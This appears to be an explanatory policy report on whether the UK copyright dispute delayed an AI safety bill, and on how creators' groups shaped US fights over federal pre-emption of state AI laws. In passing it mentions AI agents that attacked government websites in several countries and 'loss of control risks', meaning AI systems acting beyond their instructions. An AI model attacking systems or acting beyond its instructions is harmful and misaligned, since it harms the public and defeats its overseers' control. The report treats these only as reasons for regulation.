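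## Did the copyright dispute delay a British AI safety law?

The strongest evidence that a copyright dispute delayed an AI safety law comes from Britain, where ministers planned in June 2025 to cover both subjects in one bill. They have still not introduced it. But the safety legislation was already late when they made that plan, and ministers have since given reasons for waiting that are unrelated to copyright.

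### A short bill about testing

Labour came to power in July 2024 intending to introduce a short AI bill within months. According to The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more ‘comprehensive’ bill* (2025), it would have covered large language models such as ChatGPT and required companies to hand over their models for testing by the government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The planned bill responded to concerns that models might become advanced enough to threaten humanity, and it did not cover copyright.

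AISI, founded in 2023, tests models for dangerous abilities, but only if developers let it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that a developer can refuse access to a model before release or keep an incident to itself, and that AISI cannot make a developer act if the developer disagrees that a model is unsafe. The 2024 bill would have dealt with developers refusing access, but the Guardian's account mentions no power to stop a release, so a developer might still have been free to ignore the test results.

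The AI safety bill was once expected by the end of 2024, but in March 2025 the law firm Lewis Silkin wrote that it would not reach Parliament before the summer, if at all. The Guardian reported that ministers had chosen to wait and align with Donald Trump's administration because they feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Trump had revoked an AI order issued by Joe Biden, and his vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised European AI rules at a summit in Paris. Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

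Waiting for the Trump administration can't explain all of this delay, because Trump took office on 20 January 2025, after the first date had passed. Ministers may have been waiting since his election in November 2024, or the drafting may have gone slowly, and neither explanation involves copyright. The public wasn't hostile to regulation. In a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in March 2025, 88% of people thought the government should have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk.

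### The opt-out that artists rejected

In December 2024, about when the safety bill should have appeared, the government opened a separate consultation on copyright and AI. Hogan Lovells lists its four options:

- leave copyright law unchanged;
- require a licence in all cases;
- allow data mining under a broad exception;
- allow data mining unless the rightsholder opts out, with supporting measures on transparency.

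The government preferred to let AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the rights holders opted out. British law lets people mine works without a licence only for non-commercial research, so the change would have brought Britain close to the EU's opt-out rule. Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush joined a campaign against the proposal.

### Five weeks between the two Houses

The campaigners had no copyright bill to amend, so they used the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which had been introduced in the House of Lords in October 2024. It dealt with matters such as digital identity checks and the powers of the privacy regulator, and did not include the opt-out. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, led the peers who added copyright clauses. The first version of these clauses covered compliance with British copyright law and transparency about web crawlers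 and training data, but MPs removed it.

The argument then narrowed to transparency. The versions that went back and forth in May and June 2025 would have required developers to disclose their use of copyrighted material. Disclosure would have helped rightsholders find out whether a developer had infringed their existing rights, but would not have given them any new claim to payment.

Peers backed Kidron's amendment on 12 May by 272 votes to 125. Two days later MPs rejected it by 297 to 168, giving as their formal reason "financial privilege", the elected House's control over taxes and public spending. A disclosure duty costs public money if officials have to write and enforce regulations. When MPs reject a Lords amendment that carries such a cost, parliamentary procedure requires them to give the cost as their only recorded reason, even if they have other objections. By convention, peers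 then do not insist on the same amendment.

The formal reason is therefore poor evidence of what ministers objected to. In debate they argued that the disclosure duty did not belong in the data bill, and Hogan Lovells explains that they did not want to pre-empt the consultation by promising changes to copyright law. Kidron and her allies responded with new wording, and over the next three weeks peers approved it and MPs rejected it more than once. Kidron said that ministers had "shafted the creative industries". The two Houses agreed on the bill on 11 June, without a disclosure duty.

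As a concession, the government accepted a duty to publish an economic assessment of all four options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development within nine months of the bill becoming law. The report had to make proposals on technical tools for controlling access to works, developers' access to data, disclosure, licensing and enforcement, possibly by a regulator. It also had to consider systems developed abroad, a gap that Getty Images had run into when it could not show that Stability AI trained its model in Britain. Ministers had to give Parliament a progress statement after six months.

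Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, also offered a cross-party working group of parliamentarians. The chairs of the committees he invited complained that it would duplicate their work, because they had already taken evidence on the subject together.

The data bill contained no duties concerning dangerous models, so the five weeks of argument did not directly delay any safety rule. The dispute affected safety indirectly, through a promise Kyle made at the time.

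### One bill for both

In May 2025 Kyle told the Commons that AI and copyright belonged in a separate, "comprehensive" bill. On 7 June The Guardian reported that ministers now wanted copyright rules in the AI safety bill, and that it would not be ready for the next King's Speech, when the government announces its planned laws for the coming session. Several sources thought the speech might be in May 2026. The newspaper put the bill's delay at a year or more.

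A government source told the newspaper that the AI bill could settle the copyright question, and that serious work on the question would start after the data bill had passed. Ministers had decided the AI bill's main purpose in 2024, and were therefore postponing it to include a copyright policy they had not yet chosen.

Bundling copyright and AI safety into one bill, so that each depended on the other, could have helped the safety side. The peers who had defeated the government over copyright would have had a strong motive to pass the bill, and the testing duty could have passed with it. Musicians with a large following would have campaigned for at least the copyright part. But the musicians had no evident interest in AISI's access to models, and a bad copyright deal might have led them to oppose the whole bill, as European rightsholders opposed the code of practice.

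Combining safety with copyright also tied the safety duty to copyright's slower timetable. The government had just given itself until March 2026 to report on copyright, so it could hardly present a finished copyright policy before then. A few clauses on testing had to wait for copyright terms that both record companies and AI developers could accept.

The Guardian's account is the strongest evidence that the copyright dispute delayed the safety law. Ministers promised the comprehensive bill during a fight over copyright, and copyright is the only subject they are reported to have added. But according to the same account, they decided to wait for Washington before they decided to add copyright. They had already stopped working towards an early date, and nothing in the account suggests they would have introduced the narrow bill in summer 2025 if Kidron had never tabled her amendments. The plan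 to add copyright turned an open-ended pause into one of at least a year, and gave ministers a second problem to solve before they could end it.

### A report without a policy

The government published its copyright report on 18 March 2026, at the end of the nine months. It no longer preferred the opt-out. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, recalled in a letter to ministers that this came as a relief to many in the creative industries (the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026)). But the government did not choose another option, and concluded that it needed to do more work before settling its long-term approach.

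The report found that the creative industries wanted more transparency, but that people disagreed about what developers should disclose and how. Ministers announced a review of how creators can control the use of their work online, including technical standards and "best practice on input transparency". Nine months after rejecting the transparency duty Kidron proposed, they were still considering whether to introduce one.

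The government's answer had not changed five months later. *Protect creators' rights*, a petition by Phelan, called for a law requiring developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on, in enough detail for creators to enforce their rights and negotiate licences. The government replied in August 2026 that the review would consider the proposal, but that it would not change copyright law unless it was confident that the changes were workable and supported the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy. That test is demanding because the creative industries and the AI sector have opposite interests in the dispute.

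The dates fit the view that copyright delayed the safety law a second time. The new parliamentary session began in May 2026, less than two months after ministers admitted they had no settled copyright policy. A comprehensive bill introduced then would have had a major gap on copyright.

Ministers could still have returned to the narrow bill. Once they had postponed a decision on copyright, they had good reason to legislate for testing alone, but they did not. According to the law firm Walker Morris, the AI minister told Reuters that summer that the government would consider regulating advanced models if voluntary testing before release no longer protected the public well enough. That condition did not depend on a copyright settlement. Copyright may still have complicated the broader bill by mid-2026, but it does not explain the absence of a narrow bill on testing.

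### "Currently illegal"

Copyright came up again that autumn in the debate over an AI safety law. Pressure for a law had grown after AI agents built by American laboratories attacked government websites in Australia, the United States and Canada, and after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of failing to act responsibly. At the Labour Party conference, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

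According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he reasoned that Britain lacks the energy supply and data centres to build such a system, and that it is "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model there "given the copyright position that we have". He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

In 2025 ministers said they would legislate on safety once they had resolved the copyright dispute. In 2026 Narayan reversed that link, saying that leaving the dispute unresolved made safety legislation unnecessary. This is the only time a British minister gave copyright law itself as a reason not to pass a safety law.

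John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train on material that it owns or has licensed. Buyers said Narayan was describing the difficulty and expense of getting rights to very large datasets. Training without permission may infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime. Rightsholders usually enforce their rights by suing, and the developer could have to pay damages.

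The argument would be weak even if Narayan were right about the law. Copyright law gives an owner rights over copying in Britain, so a ban on training there would not apply to a model that an American company trained in Texas and sold to British hospitals. Labour's 2024 bill was concerned with models like that, and a testing duty could apply to any model on sale in Britain. A developer rich enough to license its data could also train a dangerous model in Britain without infringing copyright. Until March 2026, the government's preferred policy was a copyright exception that would have removed most of this supposed ban.

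Narayan's remark is probably a weak explanation for the delay. He made it two years after the safety bill was first due, and he also cited the lack of data centres. Within two weeks he told Parliament that the government was considering new legal provisions on AI incidents, which would make little sense if copyright had already dealt with the danger.

### Washington, reshuffles and access

The reasons for delay changed from one period to the next:

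| Period | What happened to the safety law | Reason reported or given | State of the copyright dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 to March 2025 | The testing bill missed its first date | Alignment with Washington; Britain's appeal to AI companies | Separate consultation |
| June 2025 | Ministers put it off for at least a year | They wanted one bill on safety and copyright | Last days of the fight over the data bill |
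| May 2026 | A new session began, but no comprehensive bill followed | Copyright policy unsettled (an inference from the dates) | Opt-out no longer preferred, nothing in its place |
| Autumn 2026 | Narayan saw no need for a bill | Copyright law; lack of data centres | Review of creators' control under way |
| December 2026 | Reynolds rejected a frontier AI law | Possible loss of access to the best models | Unresolved |

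Personnel changes came too late to explain the first two delays. Kyle was still technology secretary in June 2025, though Liz Kendall had replaced him by November. In 2026 Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, and by the summer the technology department had merged into a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, as Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* records. Narayan now works from the Cabinet Office, and an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance reports directly to the prime minister.

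These changes seem to have slowed the copyright work. In her letter of 13 October, Dinenage asked which minister and department were responsible for AI and copyright. She also asked when the government would launch the consultation it had planned for the summer on digital replicas of people's voices and faces, and whether an interim report on labelling AI-generated content was still due that autumn.

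The reorganisation also meant, perhaps by accident, that no one was any longer clearly responsible for both AI safety and copyright, whatever remained of the plan for a single bill. The AI minister was presenting safety policy from the Cabinet Office while Dinenage was still trying to find out who handled copyright.

The concern about America lasted longest, though it changed. In early 2025 ministers reportedly feared losing investment. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that a law on frontier AI might cut Britain off from the most advanced systems, and that no single country could pass one on its own (Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). He also opposed a legal requirement for independent tests before release, the core of Labour's 2024 plan. Officials also worried that a new regulator could make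 AISI lose its early access to American systems.

The fear has some basis. Britain depends on models from American and Chinese companies. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) said that the government had spent several weeks working with the laboratories and the American government "to retain access" for AISI to models before their release. He confirmed that AISI was now testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The effort this took shows that the access is not secure, and ministers had reason not to annoy those who grant it.

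Supporters of a law can use the same facts to argue against Reynolds. If AISI's access depends on developers' goodwill, a legal duty would at least let Britain require access when developers stop cooperating. The duty would work only if developers preferred submitting a model for tests to leaving the British market, and Britain has not tried such a duty.

The best available evidence on market access comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the centre found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith, a critic of regulation, cites the figures as proof that rules slow access. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain its 7%. The EU imposes binding duties on the same developers,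 and its figure was only four percentage points higher.

That comparison makes a general withdrawal from Britain look unlikely, but it doesn't show that Reynolds's concern is unfounded. The EU is a much larger market, so companies have more reason to accept its rules. The figures also cover releases to customers, whereas AISI needs access to models before release. Even a short delay may matter more than it used to, since defenders and attackers both use the newest models to find flaws in software.

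None of this concerns training data, and Reynolds is not reported to have mentioned copyright. The wish to stay on good terms with American companies and the US government is the only reason ministers have given both before and after the copyright plan. It probably did more than copyright to prevent a testing law from being passed. Copyright is most likely to have delayed a law between June 2025 and the spring of 2026, when ministers had publicly made a safety bill depend on it.

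### The clause in the cyber bill

One AI safety bill without copyright provisions did advance through Parliament in 2026. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the rules that protect the computer systems behind essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Kendall introduced it in the Commons on 12 November 2025. MPs finished the committee stage on 3 February 2026 and carried the bill over into the new session in May, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. By October it was in the Lords.

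In his statement of 12 October, Narayan said the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against AI-driven cyberattacks and "loss of control risks", meaning AI systems acting beyond their instructions. He said it might cover, for example, reporting near misses and investigating AI incidents so that others could learn from them. A week later, the government tabled an amendment.

Descriptions of the clause vary widely. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the clause will help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them happening again. Smith says it would let ministers regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. They could inspect a company, test its systems, require it to test its own models and impose sanctions if it refused.

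Both descriptions may be fair, because the clause gives ministers broad powers and leaves the details to later regulations. On Smith's reading, it reaches developers through their customers. If an electricity company used an American model to manage grid repairs, the government could treat the developer as a critical supplier and demand tests, even if the developer had no office in Britain. The same would apply if the company had built its tool on a model whose weights anyone can download. The scheme would presumably not cover developers whose models no essential service relied on.

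The clause is narrower than the 2024 plan because Labour's original bill would have applied to the developers of powerful models whether or not a power station used them. It is also broader, because the bill reportedly dealt only with submitting models for testing, while the clause also covers inspections and sanctions. The clause is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's claim in December that compulsory testing would be counter-productive. One possible explanation is that developers are less alarmed by a power that ministers may use against particular suppliers than by a duty that applies to every new model.

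Smith also objected to the procedure. The government tabled the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, and she expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance for scrutiny. In June 2025 ministers had told Kidron that a data bill was the wrong place for rules on AI and copyright. Sixteen months later they used the same approach as Kidron, adding AI rules to a bill about something else because it was already going through Parliament.

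In late October the bill was still at the amending stage in the Lords. Because it began in the Commons, MPs must also agree to anything peers add. Even after the bill becomes law, the clause will require little of developers until the government has consulted industry and written the regulations.

### Ten gaps

On 18 November the committee of MPs that scrutinises the business department published *Guardrails for growth*, the report that describes the weakness of AISI's position. The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. It found that Britain is a leader in AI security research but still has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It identified ten gaps:

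| Subject | What the committee found missing |
|---|---|
| Standards | Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds |
| Knowledge | A legal power to obtain models; independent checks on developers' safety claims; safety evidence before release; compulsory incident reports |
| Control | Limits on training and on a developer's internal use of unreleased models; a power to restrict or halt a model; stronger safeguards before an irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights |
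| People | Ways to hold developers liable and compensate those they harm; protection for whistleblowers |

None of the ten is about copyright or the disclosure of training data. A legal power to obtain models is much the same as the duty in Labour's narrow bill, so MPs were asking in November 2026 for what ministers had planned to introduce in 2024.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee did not think one law would be enough, so it recommended combining specific rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The committee will look at the convention next, because Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027.

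The government has shown more interest in the international part. On 30 November, just after confirming a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that probably involved AI tools, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that nations must unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) lists the four principles Burnham offered: human control, transparency, independent verification, and maximising benefits while reducing risks. He did not commit to a new law.

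Reynolds rejected such a law six days later. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, answered that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee had already acknowledged that most leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction. Byrne's approach would work only if those companies wanted British customers enough to accept the terms, and Reynolds is not willing to test whether they do.

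## How did creators' groups affect the fight over federal pre-emption of state AI laws?

In 2025, Republicans in the US Congress came close to passing a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws on copyright or safety. Congress had passed very little AI law of its own, so the clause would have left large gaps in regulation. Musicians, actors and record companies helped to defeat it, mainly through one senator from Tennessee. Their role in later pre-emption fights is much less clear.

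### Two requests from the developers

Developers had already raised copyright and pre-emption together. On 13 March 2025, OpenAI and Google published the comments the White House had invited on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI asked the government to defend fair use, arguing that American companies would lose to Chinese ones if only the Chinese could train freely on copyrighted work. It also proposed that developers who voluntarily worked with the federal government be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models. Google asked for copyright exceptions that cover training and for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

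This link was looser than the one British ministers made, because neither company made one request depend on the other. But a developer that got both would have paid fewer licence fees and had no state safety rules to follow. Hundreds of actors, directors and musicians signed an open letter that month opposing the copyright requests. The plan the White House published in July left out copyright and directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding.

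### What the moratorium would have blocked

On 13 May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, distinguishes a moratorium from ordinary pre-emption, in which a federal law replaces state laws. A moratorium pauses the states' authority and need not set federal rules instead.

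According to Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the clause covered any state law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that speed up AI adoption, laws that apply generally and, in the House version, criminal penalties. But it barred states from imposing special "data-handling" or "documentation" requirements on AI. Duties to publish a training data summary or a safety framework are both documentation requirements.

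Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, put California's law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data first on her list of laws at risk from the moratorium (Cantwell, in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*). She thought the moratorium might also block Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects a person's voice against imitation and against unauthorised use of recordings. Haykel warned that it would curb frontier-safety legislation such as New York's RAISE Act, then a bill. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that the moratorium would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

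The exception for generally applicable laws would probably not have protected state AI safety laws from pre-emption. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that experts disagree about what "generally applicable" means, but thinks a court would be unlikely to extend the exception to California's later law on frontier AI, which singles out AI companies.

Creators had an interest in preserving two kinds of state law, those against voice imitation and those requiring disclosure of training data. If a company released a song in a synthetic voice that sounded just like a well-known country singer, she could object under the ELVIS Act even if the company had licensed all its training recordings, because her complaint would be about the imitation. A songwriter whose lyrics a developer copied for training would sue under federal copyright law, whether or not the model ever imitated him. A moratorium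 on state laws would not have affected that claim, but it could have blocked a state disclosure law that might help him find out about the copying.

### A compromise that lasted less than a day

Republicans put the moratorium into President Trump's tax and spending bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps mainly non-budgetary provisions out of such bills, so Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote the clause to make states pause their AI laws if they wanted to remain eligible for certain federal broadband money. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that the Senate's parliamentarian accepted this version.

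Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. On 18 June she joined Cantwell for an online discussion with the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington State, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee. Then, as voting approached, Blackburn made a deal with Cruz.

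Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the deal shortened the pause to five years and made exceptions for state laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. The deal kept the broadband condition. The exceptions gave performers much of what they wanted on voice cloning, but they offered nothing specific to creators who wanted to know what developers had trained their models on, and they did not mention frontier safety.

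The text also restricted laws that burdened the use of AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warned that this could lead to a great deal of litigation. To defend a law like the ELVIS Act, a state might therefore have had to argue in court about how heavily the law burdened AI companies.

Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours after making it. She and Cantwell proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate passed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. Cruz, who had proposed the moratorium, voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against the amendment.

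### How much did the artists matter?

The Senate's opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the 99 votes suggest. Once the deal had collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had little to gain by voting for a measure that was going to fail. Cruz said the measure could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with him, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation*.

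The arithmetic supports his claim, though "easily" is doubtful. Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, and Andrews counts Blackburn among four Republicans who had vocally opposed the moratorium from the start. If those four and all 47 members of the Democratic caucus had voted to remove it, the amendment would have passed 51 to 49. Without Blackburn, the vote would have been 50 to 50, and an amendment fails on a tie. But one more Republican defector would have made her vote unnecessary. The moratorium would also have had to survive in the House, where Marjorie Taylor Greene and other Republicans had turned against it and the final bill passed by only four votes.

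Creators' groups therefore mattered most if they influenced Blackburn, who represents Nashville's music industry. When she explained her decision on the Senate floor, she complained that Congress had not passed online privacy laws or two bills that creators wanted, the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas and the COPIED Act, which covers AI training among other things. A week later, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, Blackburn (2025) called the vote a victory for "Children, Creators, and Conservatives". She listed copyright infringement and the copying of voices and likenesses as separate harms, and the first state law she praised was the ELVIS Act.

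Record companies and artists thanked her afterwards. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creators' groups, said the moratorium would have blocked state laws on voice clones and on "transparency about whose art was copied". The likeness exception alone would not have met both objections. The thanks show that these groups wanted the outcome but don't prove that they brought it about.

State officials had more influence over the rest of the Republican Party. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and formerly Trump's press secretary, organised a letter from Republican governors, 17 of whom opposed the moratorium. So did 40 state attorneys general (Blackburn put the number at 37) and legislators from all 50 states. These officials had their own powers to defend, and many Republican senators could not dismiss them as outsiders. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the Center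 for American Progress also opposed the moratorium. Music Business Worldwide names Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Marc Andreessen among its supporters.

Child safety probably mattered at least as much to Blackburn as music did. Inside Privacy reports that she had argued for changes to the original text partly because it would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy, and does not mention artists there. The compromise collapsed even though it had exceptions for both children and artists. Blackburn said the wording was unacceptable to "those who need these protections the most", which suggests that she and the groups advising her no longer trusted the exceptions.

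Most likely, state officials and child-safety concerns made it politically acceptable for Republicans to oppose pre-emption, and creators gave one important senator, Blackburn, an additional local reason to hold out. Public statements don't show how much each reason mattered to her.

Whatever her motives, frontier-safety laws benefited. California and New York both adopted such laws later in 2025, and under the compromise they would have risked losing federal broadband money by enforcing them. The artists had not campaigned for rules on biological weapons or loss of human control, but they helped protect state laws on these risks because Congress had used the same broad wording against every kind of state AI law.

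### A second attempt and an executive order

Republicans in Congress proposed pre-emption language again in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Governor Sanders objected again, this time with Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida (IAPP, *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*).

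Supporters of pre-emption hoped to add the language to the annual defence bill but had to drop it. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation credited a coalition of "state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions, whistleblowers" and others. The unions could include those of actors and musicians, but the group did not single out creators. Pre-emption failed this second time without a leading role for the music industry, which is a reason not to give artists too much credit for the first defeat.

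In December Trump signed an executive order on a national AI policy. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. The order also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave those on child safety in place. It made no such exception for state laws protecting artists, although it said a national framework should respect copyright.

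An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress, or pressure the states. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes such pressure on Republicans in Florida and Utah. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal pre-emption move since the order.

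### Leaving training to the courts

In a legislative framework of 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for national standards that would override state AI laws and be run by existing regulators rather than a new one (Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*).

The framework treats creators' two complaints differently. It asks Congress to protect people against unauthorised use of their voice or likeness. The White House considers training lawful, and the framework asks Congress to do nothing that would affect how judges decide the question, as Giella reports. It also suggests a voluntary system in which rightsholders could negotiate payment together. Without a special exemption, competing publishers that agreed on a price might break antitrust law.

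Leaving the dispute to the courts favours developers in practice, because they can keep training while the cases continue, and an author who cannot afford to sue gains nothing from waiting. The administration also took a side in court, even though it had asked Congress to stay out of the dispute. In September 2026 the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI in a New York copyright case, arguing that the United States has a strong interest in "rejecting any argument" that such training breaks copyright law. This does not formally contradict the administration's position, since it may tell judges what it thinks and still let them decide, and the brief does not bind the judge.

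On 29 September, AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Reuters reported in December that six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither commitment concerns training data. The administration asked developers to do more on safety in the same month that it supported one of them on copyright, so it seems to have treated the two issues separately.

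### Blackburn's attempt to join them

Two days before the White House published its framework, Blackburn released a discussion draft of what she called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The law firm Proskauer compared the two and found that both were meant to prevent a patchwork of state laws and to protect children and people's likenesses. They differed on liability, the scope of pre-emption and AI training. The framework left the training question to the courts, whereas Blackburn's draft would have amended the Copyright Act to developers' disadvantage. Giella lists the draft among the proposals to make developers liable for training on copyrighted material.

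The same draft would have given developers a duty of care towards their users and required the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks. In return, it would have replaced state laws on catastrophic risk, and most state laws on digital replicas, with federal standards. Blackburn had defended the ELVIS Act in 2025 because there was no federal protection, and her draft was consistent with that position because it proposed one.

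The draft bill is the clearest example in Washington of bundling training-data claims with AI safety rules. Developers who wanted relief from state safety laws would have had to accept liability for their training data, because the same bill that limited what states could do about dangerous models also gave creators such as songwriters a strong federal claim. In principle, the draft could have united people who cared about different parts of it.

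Blackburn's proposal also gave each side something to oppose. It would have removed developers' main defence in the copyright cases, and the White House had asked Congress not to decide whether that defence was valid. The proposal was still a discussion draft in late November 2026. Copyright may have been one reason, but the draft also covered the liability of online platforms, which is contentious enough to stop a bill on its own. The next major pre-emption bill, proposed in the House, left out copyright liability and kept the rules on catastrophic risk.

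### Three bills about training data

Members of Congress have also proposed stand-alone bills on training data. None of the three most relevant bills would require a safety test or override state laws on frontier AI.

| | TRAIN Act | CLEAR Act | AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | Hand over training records when subpoenaed | File a notice of the copyrighted works used in training | Get express consent before using personal data or copyrighted works |
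| Trigger | A copyright owner believes in good faith that a developer used their work | Release of a generative AI model | Use of the data without consent |
| Remedy | If the developer refuses, a court presumes that it copied the work unless it proves otherwise | Civil penalties | The person affected can sue for damages and an order to stop |
| Main sponsors | Senators Welch (D), Blackburn (R), Schiff (D) and Hawley (R); Representatives Dean (D) and Moran (R) | Senators Schiff (D) and Curtis (R) | Senators Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) |
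| Status | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and the House in January 2026; not passed | Introduced on 10 February 2026; not passed | Introduced in 2025; not passed |

The TRAIN Act would let a novelist find out whether a developer used her book, which she cannot learn from the EU's public training summary. According to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), the Act would use an administrative subpoena, which lets a copyright owner request records before bringing a full infringement suit. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the Authors Guild support it. Critics may object to the administrative burden and the exposure of trade secrets about model training, according to Mondaq's *New House Bill on AI Transparency Aims to Pull Back the Curtain*.

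The CLEAR Act puts the work on the developer, so an author would not need to suspect anything first. The bill comes closer to the itemised list members of the European Parliament requested in 2026. The Council for Innovation Promotion (2026), which campaigns for strong intellectual property rights, welcomed the bill but wanted to ensure the penalties would be large enough to deter developers from ignoring it.

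The Hawley–Blumenthal bill conflicts most directly with the White House's request to let the courts decide whether copying is fair use. Its general requirement for consent would make the fair use defence much less useful. A disclosure requirement alone would still leave that decision to judges.

Several senators who back creators also want rules on catastrophic risk. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another bill in 2025 that would require developers of advanced systems to take part in federal testing before release. Blackburn's draft covers both subjects. Cantwell, who sponsored the COPIED Act with Blackburn, released a framework for catastrophic risks in October 2026, the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The senators' shared distrust of large technology companies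 is a likely reason they pursue both subjects, but neither set of bills has passed.

### The House drops training data from pre-emption

By mid-2026, supporters of pre-emption were offering federal safety rules in exchange for it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, says Washington's attitude changed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. Administration officials who had dismissed warnings about national security began to take them seriously.

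On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A document from Trahan's office listed California's training-data law among those the draft would pre-empt. It described the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". Federal duties would replace those laws, and state attorneys general could enforce the federal duties.

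The draft offered safety advocates something in return for the state laws they would lose, but it offered rightsholders no comparable federal training summary. Yet the critics in Roll Call are from safety groups. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called pre-emption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought the draft did too little to justify overriding the states. Bullock considered it the best federal framework yet for frontier safety, but harmful on balance because its pre-emption was so broad. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that it traded away laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection, but she did not list copyright among them.

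Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit, and licensed outside organisations would assess the very largest developers. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable 90-day periods. Breaking such an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

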